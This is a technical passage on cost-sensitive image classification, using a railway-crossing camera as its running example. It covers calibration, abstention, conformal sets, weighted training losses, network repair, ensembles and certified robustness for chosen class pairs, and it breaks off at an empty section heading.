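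A popular correction is temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, which raises the small ones. Hartnett and colleagues used a temperature of 1.124 on ResNeXt-101, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.055 to 0.016. The average cost under the minimum-expected-cost rule went from 2.38 to 2.35, a change well within the margin of error, while accuracy dropped from 61.2% to 57.5%, presumably because more images ended up with a sensitive label. A better calibration score for the most probable class therefore doesn't show that the small probabilities have improved.

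A change in the class priors calls for a different correction. Elkan works out how a probability should change when a classifier moves to a place where the dangerous class is more or less common. The simplest form uses odds, the probability of a class divided by the probability that it's absent:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{odds of the class at the new site}}{\text{odds of the class at the old site}}$$

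At the crossing next to the school, 8% of events are persons instead of 4%, so the odds of a person are 2.09 times as high. A picture that indicates a 0.05% chance of a person at the original crossing therefore indicates a 0.104% chance at the school. If the only options are to stop the train or let it pass, this picture should stop the train at the school but not at the original crossing. Like moving a confusion rate from one site to another, this calculation assumes that people and clear crossings look the same in both places.

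The correction matters most when developers have added dangerous cases to the training set. If 43% of the training examples are failures but the real share is 8%, as in the robot navigation data, a predicted failure probability of 10% should become about 1.3%.

Even perfectly calibrated scores are right only on average. Suppose a classifier gives a group of events a 0.08% probability that people are present, and people are present in 0.08% of them. A tenth of these events happen in fog, where the true probability is 0.62%, and the rest happen in clear weather, where it is 0.02%. The train should stop in the fog, but no single threshold can separate the foggy events from the clear ones because they all have the same score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this problem grouping loss. They suggest calibrating separately within groups such as fog and clear weather, which takes less work than retraining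 the network, and they provide a way to estimate whether the gain is worth it. Their theory covers only two classes.

### What kind of calibration the rule needs

With more classes, there are several versions of calibration. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, compare them by asking which decisions each one supports:

- Confidence calibration covers only the most probable label. Of the events where the top label gets 90%, it should be right in 90%.
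- Class-wise calibration applies the same test to each class separately, so that people are present in 1% of the events where person gets 1%.
- Distribution calibration takes all the probabilities together. Among events that get 1% person, 4% animal and 95% clear, those should be the true shares. This would be enough for any cost matrix, but the data needed to check it can grow exponentially with the number of classes.

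Class-wise calibration isn't enough for the crossing, because errors in a class's probability can cancel across different kinds of event. Suppose the classifier gives person 0.8% in two equally common kinds of event. In one, the crossing looks empty, and clear gets the other 99.2%. In the other, there is a shape that could be a deer, and animal gets 50% and clear 49.2%. If people are present in 1.6% of the empty-looking events and none of the deer-like ones, the average is 0.8%, so the person probability is perfectly calibrated. Yet the rule will slow the train for the empty-looking events, when it should stop it, and stop it for the deer-like ones, when slowing would be enough. Errors in the probabilities of the other classes can cancel in the same way.

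Zhao and colleagues therefore propose decision calibration. It requires the average cost calculated from the classifier's probabilities to equal the average cost that actually results, for every cost matrix with a given number of actions (three at the crossing) and every decision rule that is optimal for one of those matrices. A railway with a decision-calibrated classifier would know in advance roughly how much harm to expect, and it couldn't reduce that harm by choosing actions with a different cost matrix. Zhao and colleagues stress that both guarantees hold only on average, not for an individual patient or a person on the rails.

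Their correction procedure searches for the way of dividing predictions by action that gives the largest average gap between the predicted and true classes within the parts. It shifts the probabilities in each part to close the gap, then searches again. They tested it on photographs of seven skin conditions, with a cost table for treating or not treating. Before the correction, the true cost was generally much higher than the predicted cost, and afterwards the two almost matched. In a larger test with 500 random cost tables and three actions, the decisions improved only slightly. The main benefit was a more accurate estimate of the cost, and this benefit was smaller on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

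Decision calibration needs a manageable number of examples, but *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that it is computationally inefficient even with only two actions. Zhao and colleagues used an approximate search to avoid this problem.

A railway that has settled on a cost matrix needs a guarantee only for that matrix. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, check the probabilities against a single stated table of costs or benefits. They calculate the expected cost of the chosen action for each event. For every range of expected costs, they then compare the average predicted cost with the average actual cost, weight the gap by the share of events in that range, and report the largest result. This test can reveal, for example, that events with a predicted cost between 0.5 and 1 actually cost 5 on average.

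The precision of the estimate doesn't depend on the number of classes, which makes the test practical for ImageNet. However, the test requires costs on a scale from −1 to 1. If the railway divides its costs by 10,000, a needless stop becomes 0.001. The error in the general guarantee shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so reaching that precision would take about a million events, even ignoring constants. The test also shows only whether the predicted costs are realistic, so a classifier can pass it and still make poor decisions, as long as it predicts their costs accurately.

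Hegazy and colleagues compared several corrections on ImageNet and found that the best one depended on the costs. Vector scaling, which adjusts each class's score separately, did best on one broad family of benefit tables and worst on another. A developer should therefore compare corrections using the application's own cost matrix.

A single total can also hide errors in different places, as Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026) show in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*. They arrange the classes in a tree and split the gap between predicted and actual benefit into a part for each branching point. At the crossing, the tree might first separate clear events from the rest, and then separate animals from people and vehicles. If the classifier underestimates how often something is there but overestimates how often it is a person, the two errors can cancel in the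 total. Futami and colleagues measure the error at each branching point before adding the parts together, and correct only the points where it is significant. They measure the error by its effect on the benefit, so confusing a person with a vehicle adds nothing to it when the train stops either way.

### Declining to decide

The classifier can also abstain and send the picture to a person in a control room. In the classic treatment, which goes back to C. K. Chow in 1970, abstention is one more action with a fixed cost. The classifier abstains whenever every label has a higher expected cost than abstaining.

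Suppose referring an event at the crossing to a reviewer costs 3, for the reviewer's time and a short delay. For the event with 1% person, 4% animal and 95% clear, the lowest expected cost of any label is 9.7, so the railway should refer it. A referral that costs more than 10 would never be worthwhile, because stopping the train never costs more than that.

In the simplest case, which Zhao and colleagues use to explain confidence calibration, every error costs 1 and the classifier abstains when its top probability is too low. This rule works badly for the crossing. An event with 50% person and 50% vehicle has a low top probability, but it needs no review because stopping the train is right in either case. An event with 99% clear and 1% person should go to the reviewer despite its high top probability, because the lowest expected cost of any label is 9.9.

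A fixed price assumes that the reviewer is always right and always free. Suppose instead that the reviewer overlooks one person in 50, like the human keeper whom the camera replaced, and then lets the train pass at full speed. A referral now costs 3 plus 200 times the probability of a person. If only person and clear are possible, the cheapest actions are:

| Probability of a person | Cheapest action |
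|---|---|
| Below 0.011% | Pass at full speed |
| 0.011% to 0.25% | Slow down |
| 0.25% to 3.3% | Ask the reviewer |
| Above 3.3% | Stop without asking |

If its reviewers were perfect, the railway would send them any case with up to a 70% chance of a person. If they miss 2% of the people, that limit falls to 3.3%, so it's worth measuring how reliable the reviewers are before giving them the doubtful cases.

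### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction also allows for doubt, but it starts from a tolerated error rate instead of a cost. It gives each event a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true one with a chosen frequency. To build a class-conditional version for the crossing, the developers would collect events with people and record the probability that the classifier gave to person in each. They would then choose a cutoff that at least 99% of these probabilities exceed, with a small correction for sample size. A new event's set would include person whenever the probability of person is above this cutoff. The other classes would get their own cutoffs. If new events with people resemble the old ones, the set will include person for 99% of them on average.

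If the train stops whenever the set includes person, the combined rate of person → animal and person → clear is limited to 1%, but neither pair has its own limit. A railway that accepts 1% for person → animal but wants person → clear below 0.1% would have to require 99.9% coverage for the whole person class. That takes at least 999 examples of people. With only 400, the method would include person in every set, and every train would stop.

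Recent work adds costs to these sets but keeps the guarantee per class. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) distinguishes Parkinson's disease, atypical parkinsonism and healthy people, and assigns a penalty to every pair of classes. A set with two labels gets an extra penalty of 0.5, and a set with all three gets an extra 1. The method then adds the penalty of the least harmful label in the set, as if the doctor would always act on that one. At the crossing, this would make the set "person or clear" look almost harmless, although someone still has to decide whether the train stops.

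With two classes, the approaches can coincide. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that if the two cutoffs add up to 1, almost every set contains a single label, and the method becomes an ordinary cost threshold. Developers can then set the cutoff from a tolerated miss rate or from the costs, but not from both independently. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes that earlier research on class-conditional sets didn't examine what the guarantees mean for the cost of decisions under human review. So a railway that needs to limit the errors for one pair of classes still has to count those errors in a test.

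### Testing the decisions

A test should cover the system's final label, after the cost rule has been applied. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends fixing the decision step during development, testing it together with the rest of the system, and using expected cost as the measure for all classification tasks. Using expected cost isn't yet common practice. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) used a language model to help review papers from three 2024 conferences, ICML, FAccT and CHIL. Accuracy was the most common measure at ICML and FAccT, at more than 50%, while CHIL papers favoured AUC-ROC, which measures how well a classifier's scores separate two classes. Speech researchers, however, widely use expected cost to test systems that recognise speakers and languages, according to Ferrer.

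The crossing classifier's normalised expected cost is 0.73, which is its cost of 61,640 divided by the 85,000 for stopping every train. A value above 1 would mean that a system's decisions cost more than taking the same fixed action on every input. Ferrer takes this as a sign of a fault in the decision step, because a system that used its scores well could always fall back on the fixed action. In the RAND experiment, giving every ImageNet photograph the same sensitive label would cost 5 for each of the 90% that are insensitive and 2 for nearly all of the rest, or about 4.70 on average. ResNeXt-101 averaged 6.47 when it picked the most probable label, a normalised cost of 1.38. With the minimum-expected-cost rule, the same network's normalised cost was 0.51.

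## Training and repairing a model to reduce costly confusions

The RAND experiment cut average costs by more than 60% with unchanged networks, but a decision rule can only use the probabilities it receives. Suppose the crossing classifier gives the four people it misses a 0.2% probability of person and 99.8% of clear, and gives the same probabilities to 2,000 events where the crossing is clear. The minimum-expected-cost rule slows the train for all 2,004. Four person → clear errors become person → animal errors, 2,000 correct labels become clear → animal errors, and their total cost falls from 40,000 to 6,000. But the slowed train may still hit the people, and no rule can stop the train for them without also stopping it for the 2,000 clear events.

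A better model might give the four people the same probability as only 20 clear events. Stopping the train for all 24 would then cost just 200. To get such a model, the developers have to change the training data, the training method or the finished network, or combine several networks.

### One weight per class or one cost per pair

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which is −ln *p* for an image whose true class gets probability *p*. The most common way to make some errors count for more is to multiply this loss by a weight for the true class, with a larger weight for persons than for clear events.

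A class weight can't distinguish between different errors on the same class. Here are two images of a person, with a weight of 10 for that class:

| Image | Person | Vehicle | Clear | Cross-entropy | With class weight | Expected cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 30% | 70% | 0% | 1.20 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Second | 30% | 0% | 70% | 1.20 | 12.0 | 7,000 |

The loss is the same for both images because it depends only on the 30% probability assigned to person. A weight of 1,000 would make both losses larger, but they would still be equal.

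Alpizar Santana and colleagues describe their training method as penalising chosen class pairs, but the loss formula in their paper has one weight per class. Raising the weight for dogs to reduce dog → cat errors would also increase the penalty for dog → horse errors.

One way to include a cost for each pair is to add the expected cost to the loss. For an image of true class *i*,

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p_i + \lambda \sum_j c_{ij}\,p_j$$

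where $p_j$ is the probability of label *j* and $\lambda$ sets how much the costs count. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the loss is 1.20 for the first image and 8.20 for the second. The cross-entropy term is still necessary, because the sum is zero whether the network labels a person as a person or as a vehicle.

The cost term in this loss has almost no effect on the worst errors, where the network gives clear nearly all the probability although a person is there. If only person and clear have any probability, the term lowers the score for clear in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where *p* is the probability of clear. This is 0.21 when *p* is 70%, but only 0.001 when *p* is 99.9%. Replacing $p_j$ in the sum with $-\ln(1-p_j)$ solves this, since the effect then grows with *p*, but it also makes labelling mistakes in the training data more damaging. If an annotator marks an empty crossing as a person, the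 high cost of person → clear will push the network hard towards the wrong answer.

Weighting also changes what the probabilities mean. With enough data and a weight of 1,000 for person, a network learns to output about 50% for person when the true chance is 0.1%. Choosing the most probable label then leads to the same decisions as a 0.1% threshold on an unweighted network. If the developers also apply the 0.1% threshold to the weighted network, they count the cost twice, and the train stops even when the chance of a person is only about one in a million. After weighted training, they should either choose the most probable label or recalibrate the probabilities before using the cost rule.

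### Class weights can fade during training

In large networks, class weights may have no lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they found no clear link between the weights and the number of images labelled as dogs.

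The networks even tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of identically weighted networks with different random starting points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the first is based on majority votes among nine networks, which makes agreement more likely.

The explanation starts with a network that already labels every training image correctly. Training can reduce its loss further by increasing the margin *z*, the amount by which the right label's score exceeds the wrong one's. When margins are large, cross-entropy shrinks roughly like $e^{-z}$, and a weight *w* only shifts the margin:

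$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \ln w)}$$

A weight of 1,000 is equivalent to 6.9 units of margin, which matters less as the margins grow. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal theory of this effect. In the simplest case, where a straight line can separate the classes, training ends up with the line that leaves the widest gap between them. Giving an image a weight of 3 is like including it three times, and the extra copies don't change where the widest gap is.

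Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that the shape of the loss causes the problem. They replace its exponential tail with one that shrinks more slowly, such as $1/z$, where $z$ is the margin. An image with weight $w$ then has a loss of $w/z$, so an image with a weight of 1,000 needs a margin 1,000 times as large to reach the same loss as an unweighted one. That ratio stays the same however long training continues.

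They tested this on photographs of celebrities and on cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats in the training set. When both losses used the same kind of weighting, theirs beat cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. The weight recommended by their theory, which covers only simple linear classifiers, is the cube of the imbalance ratio, or 1,000 for ten to one. For the cats and dogs, they used a power of 1.5, the highest that kept training stable, which gave a weight of about 32. Another specialised loss did 2% better on the same images after they tuned it thoroughly, so theirs isn't clearly the best choice.

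Byrd and Lipton found that two simpler remedies restore some of the weights' effect. L2 regularisation penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation rescales the values passed between layers. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not restore the effect. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the weights' effect fades and that L2 regularisation partly restores it. But Byrd and Lipton object that the weights' effect then depends on the strength of the regularisation, which nobody has a principled way to set.

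Stopping training early is another option, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show why it helps. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without re-weighting the loss, the network learned to separate the two common digits by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other by step 183. With re-weighting, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training reaches the same final solution with or without re-weighting, so re-weighting affects only how soon the network learns about the rare classes.

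Many developers stop training early anyway. Byrd and Lipton note that people usually train BERT, a language model, for only three or four passes through the data when adapting it to a new task. In their test, the effect of strong weights took more than 100 passes to settle. A railway that adapts an existing image network for a few passes may therefore find that its weights work well.

Weights can also work when developers retrain only the last layer of a network, which has far fewer parameters. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculate the weight that makes the error rates of two classes equal:

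$$\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}$$

Here $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of the rare and common classes, and $\delta$ is the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of training examples. Suppose the railway retrains a last layer with 512 inputs on 400 images of people and 8,000 of a clear crossing. The usual weight would be 20, the ratio of common to rare examples, but the formula gives about 54. No weight would make the error rates equal if the railway had fewer than about 5,400 images in total with the same mix of classes.

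The formula assumes bell-shaped data and a squared loss, though Stromberg and colleagues saw the same trend in real photographs, where the best weight was larger when they had less data. The railway also doesn't want equal error rates. The formula is therefore more useful as a warning that the usual weight may be too small than as a way to calculate the right one.

Byrd and Lipton find that leaving out some images of the common class does have a lasting effect. At the crossing, this would mean discarding 7,600 of the 8,000 clear images to match the 400 images of people. Stromberg and colleagues find that a well-chosen weight gives lower error than discarding images, especially when data is scarce.

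All of these experiments used weights per class, but the effect of costs per pair probably fades in the same way. When a network assigns nearly 100% probability to the true class of every training image, the wrong classes get probabilities close to zero, so the cost term is also close to zero, whatever the costs are. Developers can check this by training the network several times with low and high costs and comparing the errors on new images.

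### Extra separation for confused letters

A pairwise loss can also fail while appearing to succeed in training. In *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition*, Nouri (2026) first trained a trial network for five passes and counted its errors on 6,240 images it hadn't seen. She then selected the eight pairs of letters with the highest confusion rates. I and L had 104 errors, G and Q had 38, and each of the other six pairs had fewer than ten.

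She then trained a new network with an extra penalty for these pairs. The network represents each image as a list of 256 numbers, which defines a direction, and each letter has a direction too. For an image of an I, for example, the penalty applies unless the image's direction is closer to the direction for I than to the one for L by a set margin. Closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, and the margin ranges from just over 0.10 for the least confused pair to 0.20 for I and L.

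By the end of training, the share of cases that violated these margins had fallen from 23% to 9%. The errors on 20,800 test images barely changed:

| Errors | Ordinary training | With extra margins |
|---|---:|---:|
| I and L | 344 | 334 |
| G and Q | 137 | 145 |
| All eight pairs | 614 | 605 |
| All letters | 908 | 900 |

The new network corrected 124 of the ordinary network's errors and made 116 new ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nouri also tested both networks on images with ten kinds of disturbance, such as blur, noise and rotation, and found no significant improvement for any kind. She trained each network only once, so a repeat with different random starting values might favour either one.

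Some of these errors may be impossible to fix, because a handwritten capital I and a small l can be the same stroke. Nouri suggests that G and Q may differ only in a small detail, such as a tail, which a penalty on the whole image doesn't single out. In either case, increasing the required margin doesn't give the network new information.

The method also counts both directions of a confusion equally, such as the trial network's 38 cases of I labelled as L and 66 of L labelled as I. That does no harm with letters, but at the crossing it would discourage labelling a person as clear and labelling a clear crossing as a person equally. A railway would need separate margins for the two errors, based on the harm each could cause instead of how often it occurs.

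### Repairing a trained network

Retraining can change every parameter in a network, so it may create new errors while fixing old ones. 石川 and colleagues report that adding data or adjusting the training settings rarely reduces just one chosen error and can increase others. In *Arachne*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) point out that retraining also requires costly data and may not fix the problem. They instead repair the network by changing only a small number of its parameters. The repairs that 石川 and colleagues describe change at most a few dozen parameters out of millions.

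One way to repair a model is to find the parameters most closely linked to the error and then search for better values. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, estimate how much each layer contributes to the wrong output, then do the same for individual neurons in the layers that contribute most. Their search tries many sets of new values, keeps the best and uses them to generate the next sets, while learning which parameters should change together.

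Sun and colleagues describe two other kinds of repair. One uses mathematical constraints to find a change that provably fixes the error, but it works poorly on large networks. The other freezes the outputs of faulty neurons.

When a search targets every error at once, most of the effort may go to harmless ones. In *Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues therefore make a separate repair for each critical confusion. They then merge the repairs into one network, taking into account risk levels assigned by their partners in the car industry. At the crossing, these risk levels would affect the merge if the repairs for person → clear and clear → person changed the same parameter in opposite directions.

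Li Calsi and colleagues tested the method on three networks with driving images. They report that it worked better than retraining and repairs that ignored risk. The group later found that the parameters responsible for an error can shift during the repair, and that locating them again as the search proceeds gave better results than locating them once.

A repair needs examples of the error, and the railway has only four images of people labelled clear. A search could easily find values that correct only those four. To collect 100 such errors at a rate of 1%, the railway would need 10,000 images of people, or about 250,000 events at the crossing. Staged scenes or a simulator could provide the errors sooner, if they look enough like the real crossing.

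The side effects of a repair need checking too. Sun and colleagues call their loss of accuracy, typically below 2%, negligible. That may be true for their purposes, which were to remove planted triggers, weaknesses to attack and unfair treatment of groups. At the crossing, a loss of 2% would mean 200 more errors in 10,000 events. If just four of those errors were missed people, the repair would have doubled the most harmful confusion.

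### Combining several networks

Networks with different random starting points make somewhat different errors, so a combination can outperform its members. Alpizar Santana and colleagues combined networks to reduce risky confusions among ten types of animals and vehicles. They trained 30 ordinary networks and found nine class pairs whose risk was too high. For each of these pairs, they trained 30 more networks with extra weight on that confusion. A search program then chose which networks to combine and how much each one should count for each class.

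They measured residual risk, the amount by which the class pairs exceed the tolerated level:

| Classifier | Residual risk | F1 score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary networks, average | 5.17 | 0.790 |
| Weighted networks, average | 5.45 | 0.795 |
| Combination of two | 1.02 | 0.821 |
| Combination of five | 0.85 | 0.848 |
| Combination of ten | 0.23 | 0.855 |

F1 is a version of the F-beta score, and higher is better. On average, the weighted networks scored slightly worse than the ordinary ones. This comparison is a little unfair, because each weighted network was weighted to reduce one confusion and the score covers all nine.

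The combinations did much better, but it's unclear how much of the gain came from considering risk. Averaging ordinary networks usually reduces errors too, and the paper doesn't compare its combinations with a plain average of ten networks. The rise in F1 suggests that the combinations were better classifiers in general. The search for the combination of ten took 13 hours.

Gao and colleagues did include a plain average in their work on traffic signs. They gave each of three networks a share of the vote in inverse proportion to its risk, calculated from the severity and frequency of its errors. On the test images, the results were:

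| Method | Serious errors | Milder errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best single network | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 17 | 56 |
| Plain average of probabilities | 14 | 47 |
| Risk-weighted average | 11 | 24 |

The risk-weighted average made the fewest errors of both kinds, so it ranks first no matter how much worse a serious error is. The majority vote did worse than the best single network because two weaker networks could outvote the best one.

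However, the severities may have contributed very little. If each network's share depended only on its overall error rate, the shares would be almost the same:

| Network | Share based on risk | Share based on error rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 12.6% | 13.7% |
| VGG16 | 30.1% | 33.1% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 57.3% | 53.2% |

Gao and colleagues didn't test weights based on error rate, and those would probably have done about as well. A single weight per network also can't take advantage of a network that is poor overall but good at separating one critical pair of classes. The York method can do this to some extent because it has a separate weight for each class.

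For the crossing, a sensible start would be to average the probabilities from three networks and apply the minimum-expected-cost rule to the result. The rule accounts for the costs, so the networks only have to provide better probabilities. This works only if the networks miss different people, because if all three assign a probability near zero to the person in a dark coat, the average will also be near zero.

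### Choosing a method

Once the decision rule is in place, the developers should look at the costly errors that remain. What they find there suggests which method to try:

| Method | When to try it | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| More data | The missed cases are of a kind that is rare in the training set | Errors on that kind of case stay the same as examples are added |
| Class weights | Nearly every error on a class is costly | The new network does no better than the old one with a different threshold |
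| Pairwise loss | Some errors on a class are harmless and others are dangerous | The penalty falls in training, but the costly errors on new images don't |
| Repair | The network is good overall but makes one error repeatedly, and there are many examples of it | The repair corrects the images used in the search but not new ones, or another costly pair gets worse |
| Combining networks | There is enough computing power to run several, and they make different errors | All the networks miss the same cases |

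For every method, it is useful to compare the new network with the old one at a different threshold. Suppose a retrained network misses two people instead of four but causes 500 more needless stops. The developers should lower the old network's threshold until it also causes 500 more needless stops, then count its misses. If it now misses two people as well, retraining has only moved errors between class pairs, which lowering the threshold could have done without retraining.

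The railway should make this comparison on new events. It chose person → clear as its priority partly because of the errors in its original 10,000 events, so a method tuned to those events will look better on them than it really is. The test also needs many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 1% to 0.5%, the railway would need roughly 4,700 people for each network, or fewer if it tests both networks on the same images.

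## Making chosen class pairs robust to attack and disturbance

A retrained network that misses fewer people in a new test has improved only on events like the ones in that test. It may still fail when someone, like the saboteur with the painted tarpaulins, alters the input on purpose. Researchers mostly study this problem with adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. The change is often too small for a person to notice.

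Training with costs does not by itself protect against such changes. Zhang and Evans tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using costs for a forger who wants to turn small digits on a cheque into larger ones. Reading a 1 as a 9 cost 64, the square of the difference, while reading a larger digit as a smaller one cost only 0.1. They compared four ways of training a network. For each one they measured the average cost of accidental errors and the "robust cost", which adds up every error they couldn't rule out if an attacker changed each pixel by up to a fifth of the brightness range:

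| Training | Cost of accidental errors | Robust cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.054 | 85.197 |
| Ordinary, with costs | 0.016 | 85.197 |
| Robust, all pairs equal | 0.252 | 1.982 |
| Robust, with costs | 0.060 | 0.915 |

Adding costs to ordinary training cut the cost of accidental errors by 70% but left the robust cost at 85.197. That is the highest value these costs allow, so Zhang and Evans couldn't rule out any wrong label for any test digit. This doesn't prove that an attack exists for each digit, because their method can fail to certify a safe image.

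### Why equal protection is wasteful

Protecting all 90 pairs of digits equally reduced the robust cost to 1.982, but made accidental errors almost five times as costly as with ordinary training. A network is robust to small changes when images lie well away from the boundaries between labels. Moving a boundary away from one class usually moves it towards another, so not every class can have a wide margin.

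At the crossing, protecting all class pairs equally would include keeping a wide margin between persons and vehicles, even though the train stops for both. Only four of the twelve pairs are confusions that put a person or a vehicle in front of a moving train. Zhang and Evans conclude that training for overall robustness uses much of a network's capacity on unimportant errors. When they used the costs to allocate the protection, the robust cost fell by another half and the cost of accidents almost returned to its ordinary level.

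### Training for chosen pairs

To certify an image, Zhang and Evans consider every version of it that the attacker could produce. Finding the exact worst case is too slow for a neural network, so they use a method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, which encloses all the possible outputs in a larger, simpler region and finds the worst point there. This gives a guaranteed lead $J_j$. The true class's score exceeds the score of label *j* by at least this much, whatever the attacker does within the limit. If $J_j$ is zero or more, the attacker can't produce label *j*.

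The cost-sensitive robust error is the share of images for which this guarantee fails for at least one costly label. It excludes images from classes that have no costly confusions. At the crossing, a picture of a person would pass if no allowed change could make the classifier label it "animal" or "clear", even if some change could make the classifier label it "vehicle".

Training then minimises

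$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\text{cross-entropy}(x) \;+\; \alpha \sum_i \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{x \text{ in class } i} \ln\Big(1 + \sum_j c_{ij}\,e^{-J_j(x)}\Big)$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $N_i$ is the number in class *i* and the last sum covers the costly labels. The first term rewards correct labels on unaltered images. The second penalises small or negative leads over costly labels. With a cost of 1, a lead of 2 adds 0.13 and a lead of −2 adds 2.13. A pair with zero cost adds nothing, so the network has no reason to protect it.

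A larger factor $\alpha$ gives robustness more weight, which lowers the robust error but raises the error on unaltered images. On MNIST, Zhang and Evans chose the value with the lowest robust error among those that kept the error on unaltered images under 4%.

### How the gains depend on the pairs

They then trained separate networks for different lists of digit pairs, treating all pairs on a list as equally important. The table shows how often they couldn't certify an image against the listed confusions:

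| Protected confusions | Pairs | Uncertified, equal protection | Uncertified, chosen pairs only | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 → 9 | 1 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 90% |
| 0 → 2 | 1 | 0.92% | 0.31% | 66% |
| Any other digit → 1 | 9 | 2.23% | 0.14% | 94% |
| 8 → any other digit | 9 | 22.28% | 5.75% | 74% |
| Ten random pairs | 10 | 5.01% | 2.18% | 56% |
| Ten most vulnerable pairs | 10 | 11.14% | 7.02% | 37% |
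| Any even digit → any other digit | 45 | 13.13% | 9.44% | 28% |

The gains from protecting chosen class pairs generally shrink as more pairs are chosen. A railway that marks nearly every confusion as critical can therefore expect little more than it would get from protecting all pairs equally.

The difficulty also depends on which pairs are chosen. Protecting nine pairs that all end in the label 1 worked as well as protecting 4 → 9 alone, probably because the network only has to become less likely to output a 1. The ten most vulnerable pairs were much harder to protect. They probably include both 4 → 9 and 9 → 4, since each had an uncertified rate of about 10%. Protecting both is difficult because moving the boundary away from the fours moves it towards the nines.

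The two most harmful confusions at the crossing, person → clear and vehicle → clear, both end in clear, so the network could protect against them together by outputting that label less readily. This would cause more needless stops.

Zhang and Evans found similar gains on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The uncertified share for frog → bird fell from 19.90% to 1.20%. For all 24 confusions of a vehicle with an animal, the share fell only from 12.07% to 8.00%. In both cases, ordinary accuracy was higher than with equal protection.

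They acknowledge that their method works only for small networks and simple attacks. The network for CIFAR-10 had six layers and misclassified more than a quarter of unaltered photographs, an error rate too high for railway use.

### Certificates from random noise

*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the limit on network size by treating the network as a black box. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to every pixel of an image, has the network label the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. The most frequent label becomes the answer.

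A small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the votes can change only by a limited amount. The standard certified radius gives the size of change that the answer is sure to survive:

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

Here $p_A$ is the share of votes for the winning label, $p_B$ is the share for the runner-up and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share to a position on the bell curve, such as 0 for 50% and 0.84 for 80%. A change of size *r* can lower the winner's position by at most $r/\sigma$ and raise any other label's by at most the same amount, so the winner stays ahead as long as *r* is below the value in the formula.

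For cost-sensitive certificates, Xin and colleagues replace the runner-up. The pairwise radius uses the share of one chosen wrong label, and the groupwise radius uses the largest share among all the costly labels. Suppose a picture of a person at the crossing gets 80% of its votes for person, 15% for vehicle, 4% for animal and 1% for clear, with a noise strength of 0.5:

| Certificate | Compares person with | Radius |
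|---|---|---:|
| Standard: the label stays person | Vehicle (15%) | 0.47 |
| Groupwise: the label doesn't become animal or clear | Animal (4%) | 0.65 |
| Pairwise: the label doesn't become clear | Clear (1%) | 0.79 |

This picture fails the standard test for protection against changes of size 0.5, but the groupwise certificate shows that no change of that size can keep the train from stopping.

A radius that covers only the costly wrong labels is never smaller than the standard radius, which covers every wrong label. The standard formula subtracts the position of the most popular wrong label, and leaving labels out cannot raise that position. The two radii are equal if the most popular wrong label is one of the costly ones.

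In practice the vote shares are estimates from a limited number of noisy copies, so a certificate holds only with a stated confidence. The usual calculation cautiously assumes that all the remaining votes, 20% in the example, went to a single label, which would give a radius of 0.42 even with exact shares. Xin and colleagues also separately estimate the shares of the labels that would be serious errors, then use whichever calculation gives the larger radius.

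Their certificates apply to the label with the most votes. If the railway applied the minimum-expected-cost rule to the vote shares instead, the train could pass at full speed only when "person" got less than 0.011% of the votes. An attacker would need a change of about 2.3 to lower that share from 80% to below 0.011%. However, noise this strong would probably also produce a few votes for "person" at a clear crossing, so many trains would stop needlessly. Estimating such a small share would take tens of thousands of noisy copies of each picture.

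### How well it works on photographs

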